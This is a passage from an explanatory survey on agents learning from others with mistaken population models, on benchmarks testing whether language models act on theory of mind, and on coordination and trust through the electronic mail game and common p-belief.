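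| Believed exponent α̃ | Size of exponent if the run is wrong | Size of exponent if the run is right | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.05 | 1.58 | A wrong run can last forever |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 1.20 | Only finitely many agents act wrongly |
| 3.2 | 0.63 | 0.94 | No run lasts |

Arieli and colleagues proved that agents who are wrong about the exponent all act correctly from some point on exactly when α̃ exceeds α by less than 1. Mild condescension can even be better than accuracy. With α = 2, accurate agents also all act correctly from some point on, but the expected number of wrong actions before then is infinite, while with mild condescension it is finite. Mildly condescending agents give slightly too little weight to earlier actions, so their own actions reveal more about their signals, which helps later agents. However, each agent would choose better if it judged the others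 correctly.

In this setting, believing that others are slightly less informed than they are speeds up learning, while believing that they are slightly more informed can make a run of wrong choices permanent. An agent that is unsure how much others know therefore has some reason to err on the low side. But the result depends only on how rare extremely strong signals are, doesn't cover common cases such as normally distributed signals, and assumes that all agents make the same error.

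### Reducing the harm

Frick and colleagues' analysis supports keeping some evidence independent of other agents' behaviour, for example by giving agents new private signals throughout. By the formula above, offsetting even a 5 percent error takes a fair amount of this evidence. Agents with a wrong model may also do better if they stop learning from each other before the drift has gone far, though agents with a correct model never lose by continuing.

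Another remedy is to simplify what agents have to learn. If the drift example allows only nine cut-offs, 0.1 apart, the error never moves beliefs away from the true cut-off, because no neighbouring cut-off explains the behaviour better. If it allows 81 cut-offs, 0.01 apart, only those from 0.2 to 0.4 are stable, and beliefs in all others drift to the nearer end of that range. Frick and colleagues suggest this may be a reason for a central bank or a consumer agency to publish vague news even when it has precise information. But people who understand each other correctly will learn less from vague news.

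An agent can also try to learn the type distribution, as in hierarchical inference. Frick and colleagues note that the extreme failure cannot occur if agents share a prior that includes the true distribution. The agents may still be unable to tell a risky product in an ordinary population from a safer one in a cautious population, since both produce the same share of buyers. They may therefore never learn how risky the product is, though they won't all become certain of a wrong answer. But if their prior is concentrated on a slightly wrong distribution, they will behave for a long time as if they were certain that distribution was correct.

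Learning rules that don't model the population can also be fragile. In the DeGroot rule, the best-known simple one, agents repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions. Frick and colleagues cite a proof that one agent who slightly manipulates this rule can shift everyone else's final opinion arbitrarily far. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021) offers a coarser version, under which almost every agent in a very large network ends up close to the truth with high probability, even if there are finitely many bots or agents apply the rule with small distortions. The guarantee is only approximate, but it is good evidence that agents can learn from each other without an accurate model of the others.

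Experiments so far have revealed more about individuals than about populations. Arieli and colleagues cite Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 meta-analysis of 13 social learning experiments, in which participants gave others' choices less weight than would have earned them the most money. This resembles condescension, though other biases could explain it, and a later experiment found many people who erred in each direction. These findings don't show whether a small shared error makes a population's beliefs drift. To test this directly, researchers could tell a group that 4 percent of its recommenders are fake when the true share is 5 percent, then track the group's beliefs over hundreds of rounds.

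## Whether current AI systems act on models of other minds

An agent benefits from modelling other minds or populations only if it can both form a model of its partner and use it. Language models often have one of these abilities without the other. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers found some models that correctly predicted a partner's next move but did not use the prediction, and some that acted well on what others believed. Human performance is a useful comparison because people also fail to use some of what they know about other minds.

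### How well people do it

In a 2007 experiment, the psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom told participants about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister moves the violin to another container, then rearranges the four containers in the room so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Vicki has no reason to think the violin has left the blue container. Participants estimated how likely she was to look first in each container. Those told only that the violin was in "another container" gave the red one 23 percent on average, while those told it was in the red one gave it 34 percent. Psychologists call this form of projection the curse of knowledge.

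The effect seems to be real but is probably much smaller than this suggests. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran the task seven more times with larger samples. Knowing the violin's location raised the rating of the red container by 11 points in one experiment, by 2 to 6 points in five, and not at all in one. The overall effect was 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original. In the experiment with the 11-point rise, participants who knew that the violin was in the purple container also rated the red one higher, so something other than the curse of knowledge may have affected the ratings. Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, found the bias again in experiments with about 1,300 people.

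The director task tests whether people act on another person's view. A participant moves objects on a set of shelves at the request of a "director" on the other side, who cannot see into some of the slots. If the director asks for the small ball and the smallest ball is in a hidden slot, the participant should move the smallest one that both can see, but adults sometimes reach for the hidden one. *Error rate on the director's task* (Legg, Olivier and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier studies found more errors when people had to infer the director's view than when they followed a rule. In the 2017 study, participants made no more errors when they had to judge how an object looked to the director than when they only had to judge whether the director could see it. This suggests that the difficulty comes from taking another perspective at all, not from how complex that perspective is.

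The results also depend on the instructions. In *Perspective-taking across cultures*, Taiwanese adults were as egocentric as British ones, although earlier experiments by Wu and co-workers had found no egocentric choices. A likely reason is that Wu's instructions were ambiguous unless participants considered what the director could see, which prompted them to consider it. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* notes that adults easily pass tests of understanding other people's beliefs, but vary widely in whether they use that understanding in conversation. In 2017, for example, the television judge Prue Leith tweeted her congratulations to the winner of a baking contest hours before the final aired in Britain, because she forgot that she was in a different time zone.

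### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most tests of language models miss this difference between understanding and use. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what other agents will do or to report what they believe, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond well to them. They measure the second by regret, the reward that an agent loses by not giving the best response to its partner:

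Σ_t (r*_t − r_t).

Here r*_t is the reward in round t from the best possible policy against this partner, and r_t is the reward the agent received.

Their simplest test is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always plays the same move. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, so random play has an average regret of 1 per round. The researchers also asked each model to predict the partner's next move, and calculated what its regret would have been if it had always played the best reply to its prediction.

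| System | Correct predictions | Actual regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning algorithm | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The Llama 2 models nearly always predicted their opponent's next move correctly, yet they played little better than at random. Mixtral's predictions were wrong only 3.3 percent of the time. The best reply to a wrong prediction either ties or loses, scoring on average 1.5 points less than a win. If Mixtral had always played the best reply to its prediction, it would therefore have averaged only about 0.05 points per round less than if it had won every round.

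Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.24 when its prompt included its partner's actual next move, and 0.15 when the prompt also stressed maximising its reward. The simple algorithm did better in both cases, even though it had to discover everything by trial and error. Removing the table of payoffs from the prompt reduced Llama 3's regret further, to 0.10, so part of the problem seems to have been the model's difficulty in using a long prompt.

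Riemer and colleagues argue that agents that work with people need to respond to the partner they have, rather than play randomly to protect against the worst possible one. A game theorist might defend random play in rock, paper, scissors because no opponent can exploit it, but it gives up an almost certain win against somebody who has played rock 50 times in a row.

DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, shows the reverse pattern. It won nearly every round even though it predicted its partner's moves poorly. An agent can do this by repeating whatever has just won, without modeling its partner, so beating a fixed partner is weak evidence of a partner model. Riemer and colleagues accept that possibility because they define functional theory of mind by what an agent achieves, regardless of how it does so. Against tit-for-tat partners, whose moves depend on the other player's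 last move, DeepSeek-R1's regret in rock, paper, scissors rose to 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the simple algorithm. It did better than the algorithm in a coordination game with the same kind of partner.

These models date from 2023 to early 2025. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, April 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on real conversations from counselling and persuasion. Most identified a speaker's beliefs, desires and other mental states correctly at least 80 percent of the time. When given only a description of those mental states and asked which of four continuations of the conversation fitted it, most scored near or below the 25 percent expected by chance, but Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83 percent. A professional expert correctly answered all 20 questions in a sample.

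Yadav and colleagues call this second task functional. By Riemer's definition it is still literal, because the model predicts what somebody will say and does not have to respond. The result shows that many models fail at the earlier step of working out what behaviour follows from a belief.

### Household tasks with private information

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured reporting and acting on the same tasks. In this benchmark, released in May 2026, two or more agents work together in a simulated house. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, can send only a few messages, and knows things the others don't. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs on while only its partner can reach that cabinet, so it has to tell the partner before the partner guesses.

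Each task has a formal goal with a physical part, such as "the fridge is open", and a knowledge part, written as K_a(K_b(φ)) for "agent a knows that agent b knows φ". The agents solve the task if they achieve the physical part. At the end, they answer questions based on the knowledge part, such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in.

An AI coding agent wrote the tasks, and each task had to pass several checks:

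- A program confirmed that the goal was well formed and that its statements about knowledge were nested to the required depth.
- Two language models rated the task on criteria such as whether it really needed every agent.
- In a trial run, all the agents received all the private information. If they still failed, the researchers rejected the task, because the difficulty lay in something other than who knew what.

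Without the trial run, 51 percent of the tasks would have been physically unsolvable. The researchers also checked the depth of 50 tasks by hand and found one error.

The table shows average results over three runs of each task.

| Model | Standard tasks solved | Standard belief questions | Hard tasks solved | Hard belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
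| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

Juneja and colleagues report as their main result that no model solved any hard task in all three runs. This measure is very strict. The best average on the hard tasks was success in 8.3 percent of runs, and a model with that chance on every task would succeed in all three runs on only about one task in 1,700. The percentages imply that each set had only 40 tasks, although the paper describes sets of 150. With so few tasks, the averages would lead us to expect a score of zero. The averages are more informative than that score, and they are very low.

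The hard tasks were also designed to be difficult. The coding agent wrote them from examples, 90 percent of which GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-v3.2 or a Claude Sonnet model had failed. The low scores therefore don't show how often models fail at ordinary household tasks. But success rates also fell sharply for the Gemini models, which weren't used to select the examples, so the tasks expose weaknesses that several models share.

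The gap between reporting and acting is less consistent than the main result suggests. On standard tasks, both Gemini models scored higher on solving the tasks than on answering belief questions. Gemini-Pro's score on the belief questions more than doubled on the hard tasks, which suggests the questions there were easier. Some attempts by Kimi-K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 are missing and count as failures, which makes those models' scores harder to interpret.

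The researchers' review of 40 failures gives more direct evidence about what went wrong. They attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one case, an agent told its partners which cabinet to use only after they had run out of messages and put the object on the wrong one. In another, an agent kept asking a partner to act in a room the partner could not enter. These mistakes suggest that the agents did not track their partners' situations while planning. They could also reflect poor planning, since planning with few messages would be hard even for an agent with a perfect model of its partners.

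### Tasks on which models do act on beliefs

Some models act on other minds quite well in simpler settings. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (June 2026), Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues gave six models goals for what characters in a simulated building should believe. The models could not talk to the characters, but could move them and objects between rooms. For example, to make Liam believe that a clock is in the lobby when it is in the office, a model can bring him to the lobby while the clock is there, send him away, and then move the clock to the office.

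GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 percent of 600 tasks. It was the only model to outperform the human participants, who had first passed two simple versions of the task. Its success depended more than theirs on the problem's setting, such as a hotel or a military base. All the models and the people had more difficulty creating false beliefs than true ones, because a false belief requires keeping something out of a character's sight.

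Slater and colleagues also turned each task into questions about what the characters would believe. On false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it only had to answer questions. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. So not every model shows a gap between literal and functional theory of mind on every task.

Differences between the two benchmarks probably explain much of the contrast. Slater's characters do nothing unless the model moves them, and the model has full information about where everything is. In the household tasks, partners have their own plans, and each agent has to infer what the others know from limited messages. Performance in the first setting shows that GPT-5 can use others' beliefs in a plan, but not that it can keep a model of its partners up to date while several agents act at once.

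An agent may also fail to act on a belief for reasons that have little to do with other minds. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied agents in simple grid worlds and found that they often represented facts about their surroundings and the value of their options more reliably than they acted on them. In *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), an agent that could see its surroundings stated a belief but then moved in the wrong direction because it had confused its own frame of reference. Both results suggest that part of the gap between belief and action is a general weakness in turning knowledge into action.

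Not every failure of a team of AI agents shows a lack of theory of mind. *ToMAS* (2026) attributes some failures to weak reasoning about partners but warns that others may come from badly designed protocols or misuse of tools. It also cites evidence that capable models sometimes coordinate poorly even when they lose nothing by helping, which is a failure to cooperate rather than to understand.

### Projection in negotiations

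An agent's model of its partner can also be wrong from the start. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reports on 160 negotiations between language models over job offers and supplier contracts. The paper describes the models only as "two model families", so it is unclear how the results relate to any particular system.

Each negotiation covered five issues, each with five possible outcomes. Each side had a private table that divided 100 points among the issues. On one issue both sides wanted the same outcome, as when an employer and a new employee prefer the same starting date. There were 5⁵ = 3,125 possible deals, few enough for the researchers to check them all and identify the Pareto-optimal ones.

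The models reached a deal 96.2 percent of the time, but only 0.7 percent of the deals were Pareto-optimal. They lost 20.5 percent of the value the two sides could have gained together. On the issue where both sides wanted the same thing, they missed the best outcome in 76.6 percent of deals. A deal picked at random from those acceptable to both sides would have lost slightly more value overall but done about as well on that issue.

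After each negotiation, the researchers asked the models about their partners. The models identified the partner's top priority 51.2 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They were almost equally confident when right and when wrong. Some negotiators were allowed to misrepresent their priorities, so even perfect inference might not have reached 100 percent accuracy.

To test whether models project their own priorities onto a partner, Li and colleagues showed the same transcripts to a model that had not taken part and varied only that model's own payoffs. The model identified the partner's top priority 66.6 percent of the time when its payoffs matched the partner's, and 51.6 percent of the time when they were reversed. Rewriting the partner's messages in a different tone changed accuracy by only 5.3 points, and describing the partner as senior or junior did not change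 it.

Some projection can be reasonable, because an agent's own preferences are a small sample of what similar agents want. But here the researchers had assigned the reader's payoffs, which therefore gave the reader no information about the partner. The result also means a test overstates a model's theory of mind if the characters want what the model wants. An agent that projects will do worst with partners whose preferences differ from its own, and those are the partners it most needs to model.

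The negotiators were better at predicting what their partner believed about them. They were correct 72.5 percent of the time, even though the partner's beliefs were right only 51.2 percent of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that both sides were drawing on their shared conversation rather than on separate models of each other's private preferences.

These findings have two main limits. A single model answered all the questions about partners, so another might project less. Understanding the partner was also only weakly linked to reaching a good deal. Negotiations with more accurate models of the partner lost 20.0 percent of the available value, compared with 21.3 percent for the rest. Improving those models might therefore not have helped much unless the negotiators had also learned to use them.

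### Why GPT-5 can avoid the curse of knowledge

GPT-5 shows no curse of knowledge in the violin task. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot gave the task to several OpenAI models in a paper published in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 always gave the blue container a probability of almost 100 percent, whether or not it was told where the violin was. The older GPT-4o-mini gave it only 12 to 35 percent and spread the rest over places where the violin might be. GPT-4o gave it 43 percent when it was not told where the violin was and about 77 percent when it was, which is the opposite of what the curse of knowledge would produce.

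This is compatible with a model projecting its own preferences onto a partner in negotiations. The violin story states where Vicki put the violin and that she was away when it moved, so a reader has to guess almost nothing about her belief. In a negotiation, the partner's priorities are uncertain, and Li and colleagues found that their model assumed they matched its own payoffs. False-belief stories are also common in psychology texts, so a language model may have learned how they usually end. The two studies may have used different models, and one concerns knowledge while the other concerns preferences. Running one model on negotiations that reveal different amounts about the partner would show how much of the difference comes from missing evidence.

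GPT-5's unbiased reasoning led it to expect people to be more rational than they were. When Yongsatianchot asked it how an average participant would respond, it predicted that people would give the blue container 80 to 85 percent. In Birch and Bloom's experiment, the figures were between 59 and 71 percent. The curse of knowledge can't explain all of this gap, since even participants who did not know where the violin was gave the blue container only 71 percent.

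One reason may be that GPT-5 relied on published research. In about half of its written reasoning, it cited studies in which 80 to 90 percent of people choose the original container, but those studies usually had two containers rather than four. Expecting too much rationality is like setting β too high in inverse planning. An observer that does this will often mistake a person's error for an unusual preference, which makes the identifiability problem worse.

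### Beliefs about beliefs in the newest models

Many tests also overstate how well models follow beliefs about beliefs. Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch somebody move a cake, and each sees the others watching. A model can say where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is without four levels of reasoning, because the answer is where they all saw it go. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) checked the fourth-level questions in an earlier benchmark and found that only three out of 120 depended on a different event at each level.

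They wrote 1,000 questions without this shortcut and asked four recent models to answer directly.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 14.5% |

Level-1 questions are about what one character believes. The models make many errors once they reach level 2, where the questions are about what one character thinks another believes. These errors matter for any agent whose partner is also modelling it. Even when GPT-6 Sol reasoned step by step, it answered only 58 percent of level-2 questions about the written stories correctly. People did worse, with 33 percent correct across all levels, but they heard or read only three stories and could not go back to them while answering.

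Even a single character's beliefs can be hard for a model to extract from a story. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tested models in May 2026 on listing what each character believed and on classifying given beliefs, for example as true or false, or as private or shared. The best accuracy at classifying was 86 percent, but the best score for listing was only 62 percent, on a measure that penalises both missing and incorrect beliefs. The models had particular difficulty working out which characters had access to which facts. A model can therefore answer a question about one belief correctly without accurately tracking what each character knows.

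### When adding a theory-of-mind module helps

If a model does not track other minds reliably, a designer can add a module that does so explicitly. One such module is HOPTRACE (You et al.). A language model reads the story once and records each event, who saw it, and who knew that they saw it. An ordinary program then finds the latest event that matters at each level of a question. Averaged over the four models, HOPTRACE answered 76.6 percent of the questions about written stories correctly, compared with 55.2 percent for step-by-step reasoning. For GPT-6 Sol, level-4 accuracy rose from 42 to 76 percent, but level-1 accuracy fell from 94 to 89 percent.

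This comparison favours HOPTRACE because the researchers designed the questions using the same kind of records. On an older benchmark, GPT-6 Sol improved only from 80.3 to 82.4 percent, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved from 62.5 to 87.6 percent. The module seems to help most when the model would otherwise lose track of who saw what.

Modules have had less predictable effects on actions. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) describes a simulated city in which three agents delivered food, medicine and security to districts whose health fell when they ran short of supplies. In some runs, before choosing an action, the agents had to write down what they expected the others to do. In other runs, they instead wrote down their own beliefs about the city, which a logic program checked for contradictions, and in others they did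 both.

GPT-4o kept the districts healthy with or without these additions, which left little room for improvement. Stronger models sometimes coordinated better when they predicted their teammates' actions. Weaker models often predicted them wrongly and then acted on the mistake. But ability alone does not explain which models benefit, because Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did best when it wrote down only its expectations about its teammates. It was less reliable when it also wrote down its beliefs about the city, perhaps because it had too much to keep track of. All five models that Kostka and Chudziak tested were old by 2026, so newer ones may respond differently.

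Riemer and colleagues tried a similar addition, in which a model predicts its partner's move and then takes the prediction into account. With Llama 3 70B, this reduced regret from 0.44 to 0.26 in rock, paper, scissors but increased it from 1.39 to 1.61 in a coordination game. The same model sometimes chose badly even when it knew the partner's actual move, so a more accurate prediction would not have been enough to prevent these bad choices.

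Some models may instead need help with the step from beliefs to behaviour. Weaker models' accuracy rose by up to 76 points when Yadav and colleagues gave them Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning about how a conversation would continue. This suggests the weaker models could follow such reasoning even if they could not produce it. However, a good argument for one option may also give away the answer.

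To reduce projection, Li and colleagues propose that an agent write down a hypothesis about its partner before it sees its own payoffs. They have not tested this. It could keep the agent's own preferences from shaping its first impression, but it would not help an agent that predicts its partner correctly and then plays a move that doesn't fit the prediction, as Mixtral did in rock, paper, scissors.

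## What differing minds mean for coordination and trust

Two agents can model each other well, act on those models and still fail to coordinate, because each agent's best action may depend on what it believes the other believes, what the other believes about that, and so on without end. Trust is also harder when minds differ, because an agent's report depends on how that agent perceives and reasons as well as on what is true.

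### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes two agents who do best by choosing the same action but start with different information. Each can play safe or bold. The situation is ordinary with probability 0.51 and favourable with probability 0.49, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. The payoffs below are one case of the general form in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*.

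| | Ordinary situation | Favourable situation |
|---|---|---|
| Both play safe | 1 each | 0 each |
| Both play bold | 0 each | 1 each |
| Only one plays bold | −2 for that agent, 0 for the other | −2 for that agent, 0 for the other |

Only agent 1 learns whether the situation is favourable. If it is, agent 1's computer automatically emails agent 2. Agent 2's computer confirms, agent 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops at the first loss. On average, 99 emails get through.

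With common knowledge that the situation is favourable, both agents could play bold and earn 1. With the emails, neither ever does:

1. Agent 1 plays safe when it knows that the situation is ordinary.
2. Agent 2 plays safe if no email arrives. Either the situation is ordinary, which has a probability of 0.51, or the first email got lost, which has a probability of 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049. Agent 2 is therefore 99 percent sure that the situation is ordinary.
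3. Agent 1 plays safe if it has sent an email and received no confirmation. Its own email got lost with a probability of 50.25 percent, and the confirmation got lost otherwise. If its own email got lost, agent 2 plays safe by step 2. Playing bold would therefore earn at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2 ≈ −0.51, while playing safe earns 0.
4. Agent 2 plays safe if one email has arrived and nothing has followed its confirmation. The confirmation probably got lost, which would leave agent 1 in the position described in step 3.
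5. The same reasoning applies after the second confirmation, the third and every later one.

After 99 deliveries, both agents know that the situation is favourable, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels. But each still thinks its own last email is slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply to it, and this doubt is enough to make both choose the safe action.

The failure depends on each agent choosing for itself. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, show for a similar problem about two generals that agents who reliably follow rules can nearly avoid it. In the email game, agent 1 could play bold whenever the situation is favourable, and agent 2 whenever at least one email has arrived. Both would then play bold in 99 percent of favourable situations. But if agent 1 is free to break the rule, it would rather play safe when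 no confirmation comes. Agent 2 can foresee this, and the unravelling starts again. Two robots running one company's protocol can therefore coordinate with much less shared knowledge than two robots acting for different owners.

People don't seem to reason like the agents in the proof. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) reports an experiment with a simpler coordination game, in which participants treated a moderate number of levels of shared knowledge as common knowledge and tried to coordinate. An agent dealing with people should therefore not assume that they will play safe whenever they should in theory.

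### How much shared confidence is enough

In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) replaced the certainty in common knowledge with high probability at every level. Something is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. According to *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (2020), agents with common belief behave approximately like agents with common knowledge, but agents who have many levels of knowledge without common knowledge do not.

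How high p must be depends on the payoffs. If an agent in a favourable situation expects its partner to play bold with probability q, playing bold earns q − 2(1 − q), which is at least 0 if q is at least 2/3. More generally, if success is worth M and playing bold alone costs L, the agent needs

q ≥ L / (L + M).

The 75 percent share Alice needed before she signalled in the cat and dog game is a threshold of the same kind. *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015) gives the general condition. In a game with finitely many actions, if each agent would do strictly worse by abandoning an outcome while the others stick to it, some level of shared confidence below certainty is enough to support that outcome, even if the agents have different priors.

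A single announcement can support coordination better than 99 emails, because it gives each agent a better idea of what the other knows, even though it is less reliable than an email. Suppose neither agent learns the situation directly, but a loudspeaker announces it whenever it is favourable, and each agent independently hears the announcement with probability 0.9. An agent that hears it knows the situation and is 90 percent sure that its partner heard it too. Since this is more than the required 2/3, both can play bold on hearing it, and both do so in 81 percent of favourable situations. In the email game, the favourable situation is never common p-belief for any p above 0.4975, however many emails get through.

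Shared confidence makes bold play possible but doesn't guarantee it, because always playing safe is also an equilibrium. Each agent still needs a reason to expect the other to act boldly. Morris and Shin add that coordination becomes much harder when agents can choose from a continuous range of actions. In their example, all agents want to match each other, and some shared choices are better for everyone than others. Even if the best choice is common p-belief with p very close to 1, in the only equilibrium agents stick to one fixed action regardless of which choice is best.

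Agents can also overestimate how much confidence they share. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, considered two agents who are each confident of a fact, confident that the other is confident of it, and so on. This can be true almost all the time without the fact ever being common p-belief, for any p above 1/2. Common p-belief requires each agent to be confident of both agents' beliefs at once, and an agent can be 90 percent sure of each of two things but less sure of both together.

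### Signals that agents perceive differently

Agents with different senses may doubt whether their partner noticed a signal. If a share c of the population cannot hear the loudspeaker, an agent that hears it should estimate that the probability that its partner also heard it is 0.9 × (1 − c). Once c is above 26 percent, this probability falls below 2/3 and playing bold is no longer the better choice. The majority who can hear then lose the benefit of the announcement even when they meet each other, unless they can tell who can hear.

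Doubt about a partner's beliefs can do the same damage even when both agents can hear. Suppose agent 1 knows that agent 2 can hear, but thinks there is a 50 percent chance that agent 2 believes agent 1 is deaf. Agent 1 then expects agent 2 to play bold with probability at most 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so it plays safe. If agent 2 has no such doubts and doesn't suspect that agent 1 has any, it plays bold alone and loses 2.

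More information doesn't necessarily solve a coordination problem. *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (2015) considers a general who sees his messenger safely cross the first valley. The message is now more likely to arrive, but how the general should act on the sighting depends on how the other general treats such sightings, so the two must also coordinate on how to interpret the evidence.

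Signals work better when everyone can perceive them and knows that everyone else can too. Traffic lights put red at the top, so drivers who can't distinguish the colours can tell them apart by position. Agents can also reduce the loss from failing to coordinate. If an agent that played bold alone lost 0.9 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to 0.47, and a single email would be enough for both to play bold.

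### Honesty, information and perception

Rubinstein's emails are always true, and the agents always understand them. Real reports can go wrong in at least three ways. Suppose a delivery robot reports that a bridge is clear. It may be lying because it wants another robot to cross first. It may be relying on what it saw an hour ago. Or it may be looking at the bridge now with a camera that doesn't show ice. Trusting a sender therefore involves separate judgements about its honesty, its information and its perception, which includes its likelihood model. If a sender has been right 70 percent of the time, that record doesn't show which of the three failed in the other 30 percent.

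Honesty depends partly on what the sender wants. Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Model Agents*, apply a 1982 result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel to AI agents that run a mobile network. In the standard case, a quantity such as demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The receiver wants to match it, and the sender wants the receiver's choice to be higher by Δ. The largest number of different messages that the receiver can believe is

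N = ⌈−1/2 + 1/2 · √(1 + 2/Δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If Δ is 0.1, N is 2. The sender can credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the receiver responds with 0.15 or 0.65. At exactly 0.3 the sender would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by lying. With Δ at 0.01 there can be seven messages. At 0.25 there is only one, which carries no information. A faster connection or a richer language doesn't help, because the limit comes from the difference in goals.

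### A message as evidence about its sender

Chergui and colleagues describe a failure in which every agent is honest and every measurement is accurate. After an outage, thousands of phones try to reconnect to a neighbouring cell at once. Their requests crowd out ordinary data, so use of the data channels falls below 2 percent. An agent that has learned only from ordinary traffic concludes that the cell is idle and recommends switching off part of it. An energy-saving agent does so, which turns a temporary overload into an outage.

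The receiver got a conclusion and treated it as a fact. Between the state of the network and the message came what the sender could observe and how the sender interpreted it. Chergui and colleagues therefore have the receiver estimate the sender's type φ, in Harsanyi's sense, from all its messages so far. The receiver's estimate of what the sender believes is

Q(s) = Σ_φ P(b = s | m, φ) · P(φ | history),

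where b is the sender's belief, m its latest message and s a possible state of the network.

How much confidence a message justifies depends on what the receiver knows about the sender. Suppose a cell is equally likely to be idle or overloaded. A sender with experience of overloads is right 95 percent of the time, while one without it says "idle" 95 percent of the time whatever the cell's state. If the receiver knows that the sender is experienced, "idle" justifies 95 percent confidence that the cell is idle. If it knows that the sender is inexperienced, "idle" justifies only 50 percent. If it thinks both types of sender are equally likely, "idle" justifies 66 percent confidence, but "overload" would justify 91 percent confidence in an overload, because an inexperienced sender rarely says it. If this last receiver also knows that the sender said "idle" during an earlier overload, it becomes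 95 percent sure that the sender is inexperienced, and a new "idle" justifies only 51 percent confidence that the cell is idle.

This approach also helps with disagreement. A peer that disagrees may have seen something the receiver has not, which is a reason to trust it more, or may have misread evidence that both have, which is a reason to trust it less. To tell these apart, the receiver works out what a peer with access to those particular measurements ought to report. It then weights the peer's belief by

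w = 1 − exp(−ηγ), with γ = S / (N + ε).

Here S is the confidence the peer asserts, and N is how far its report departs from what the receiver expected. The constant η sets the scale, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

Chergui and colleagues tested the method on five simulated agents, each running a small language model. The receiver and three of its peers had no experience of overloads and believed the cell was idle. Only the fourth peer, the Mobility Manager, judged it correctly.

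| Peer | Conclusion | Confidence S | Departure N | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility Manager | Overload | 40.0 | 6.7 | 0.45 |
| Energy Saver | Idle | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.17 |
| Slice Guardian | Idle | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.16 |
| Anomaly Detector | Idle | 2.9 | 12.0 | 0.04 |

The receiver also gave its own belief a low weight of 0.17, and it chose the right action every time. A rule that lowers trust in peers for disagreeing ranked all three wrong peers above the right one.

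The result depends heavily on the wrong agents reporting low confidence. The Mobility Manager departed further from the receiver's expectations than two of the wrong peers did, but it got the highest weight because it reported more than ten times as much confidence. If the Anomaly Detector had been equally confident, its S/N would have been about 3.3, well above those of the other two wrong peers. Chergui and colleagues propose limiting such overconfidence by scoring agents on their long-run accuracy, and they list getting reliable confidence figures from language models as an open problem.

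They also conclude that agents should model each other to exactly two levels. In their test, the receiver chose correctly 5 percent of the time with one level, 100 percent with two and 8 percent with three. They argue that a third level concerns beliefs that no measurement can check. This is a good reason to be cautious about deeper models, but one simulated emergency can't establish a general limit.

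### When agreement is weak evidence

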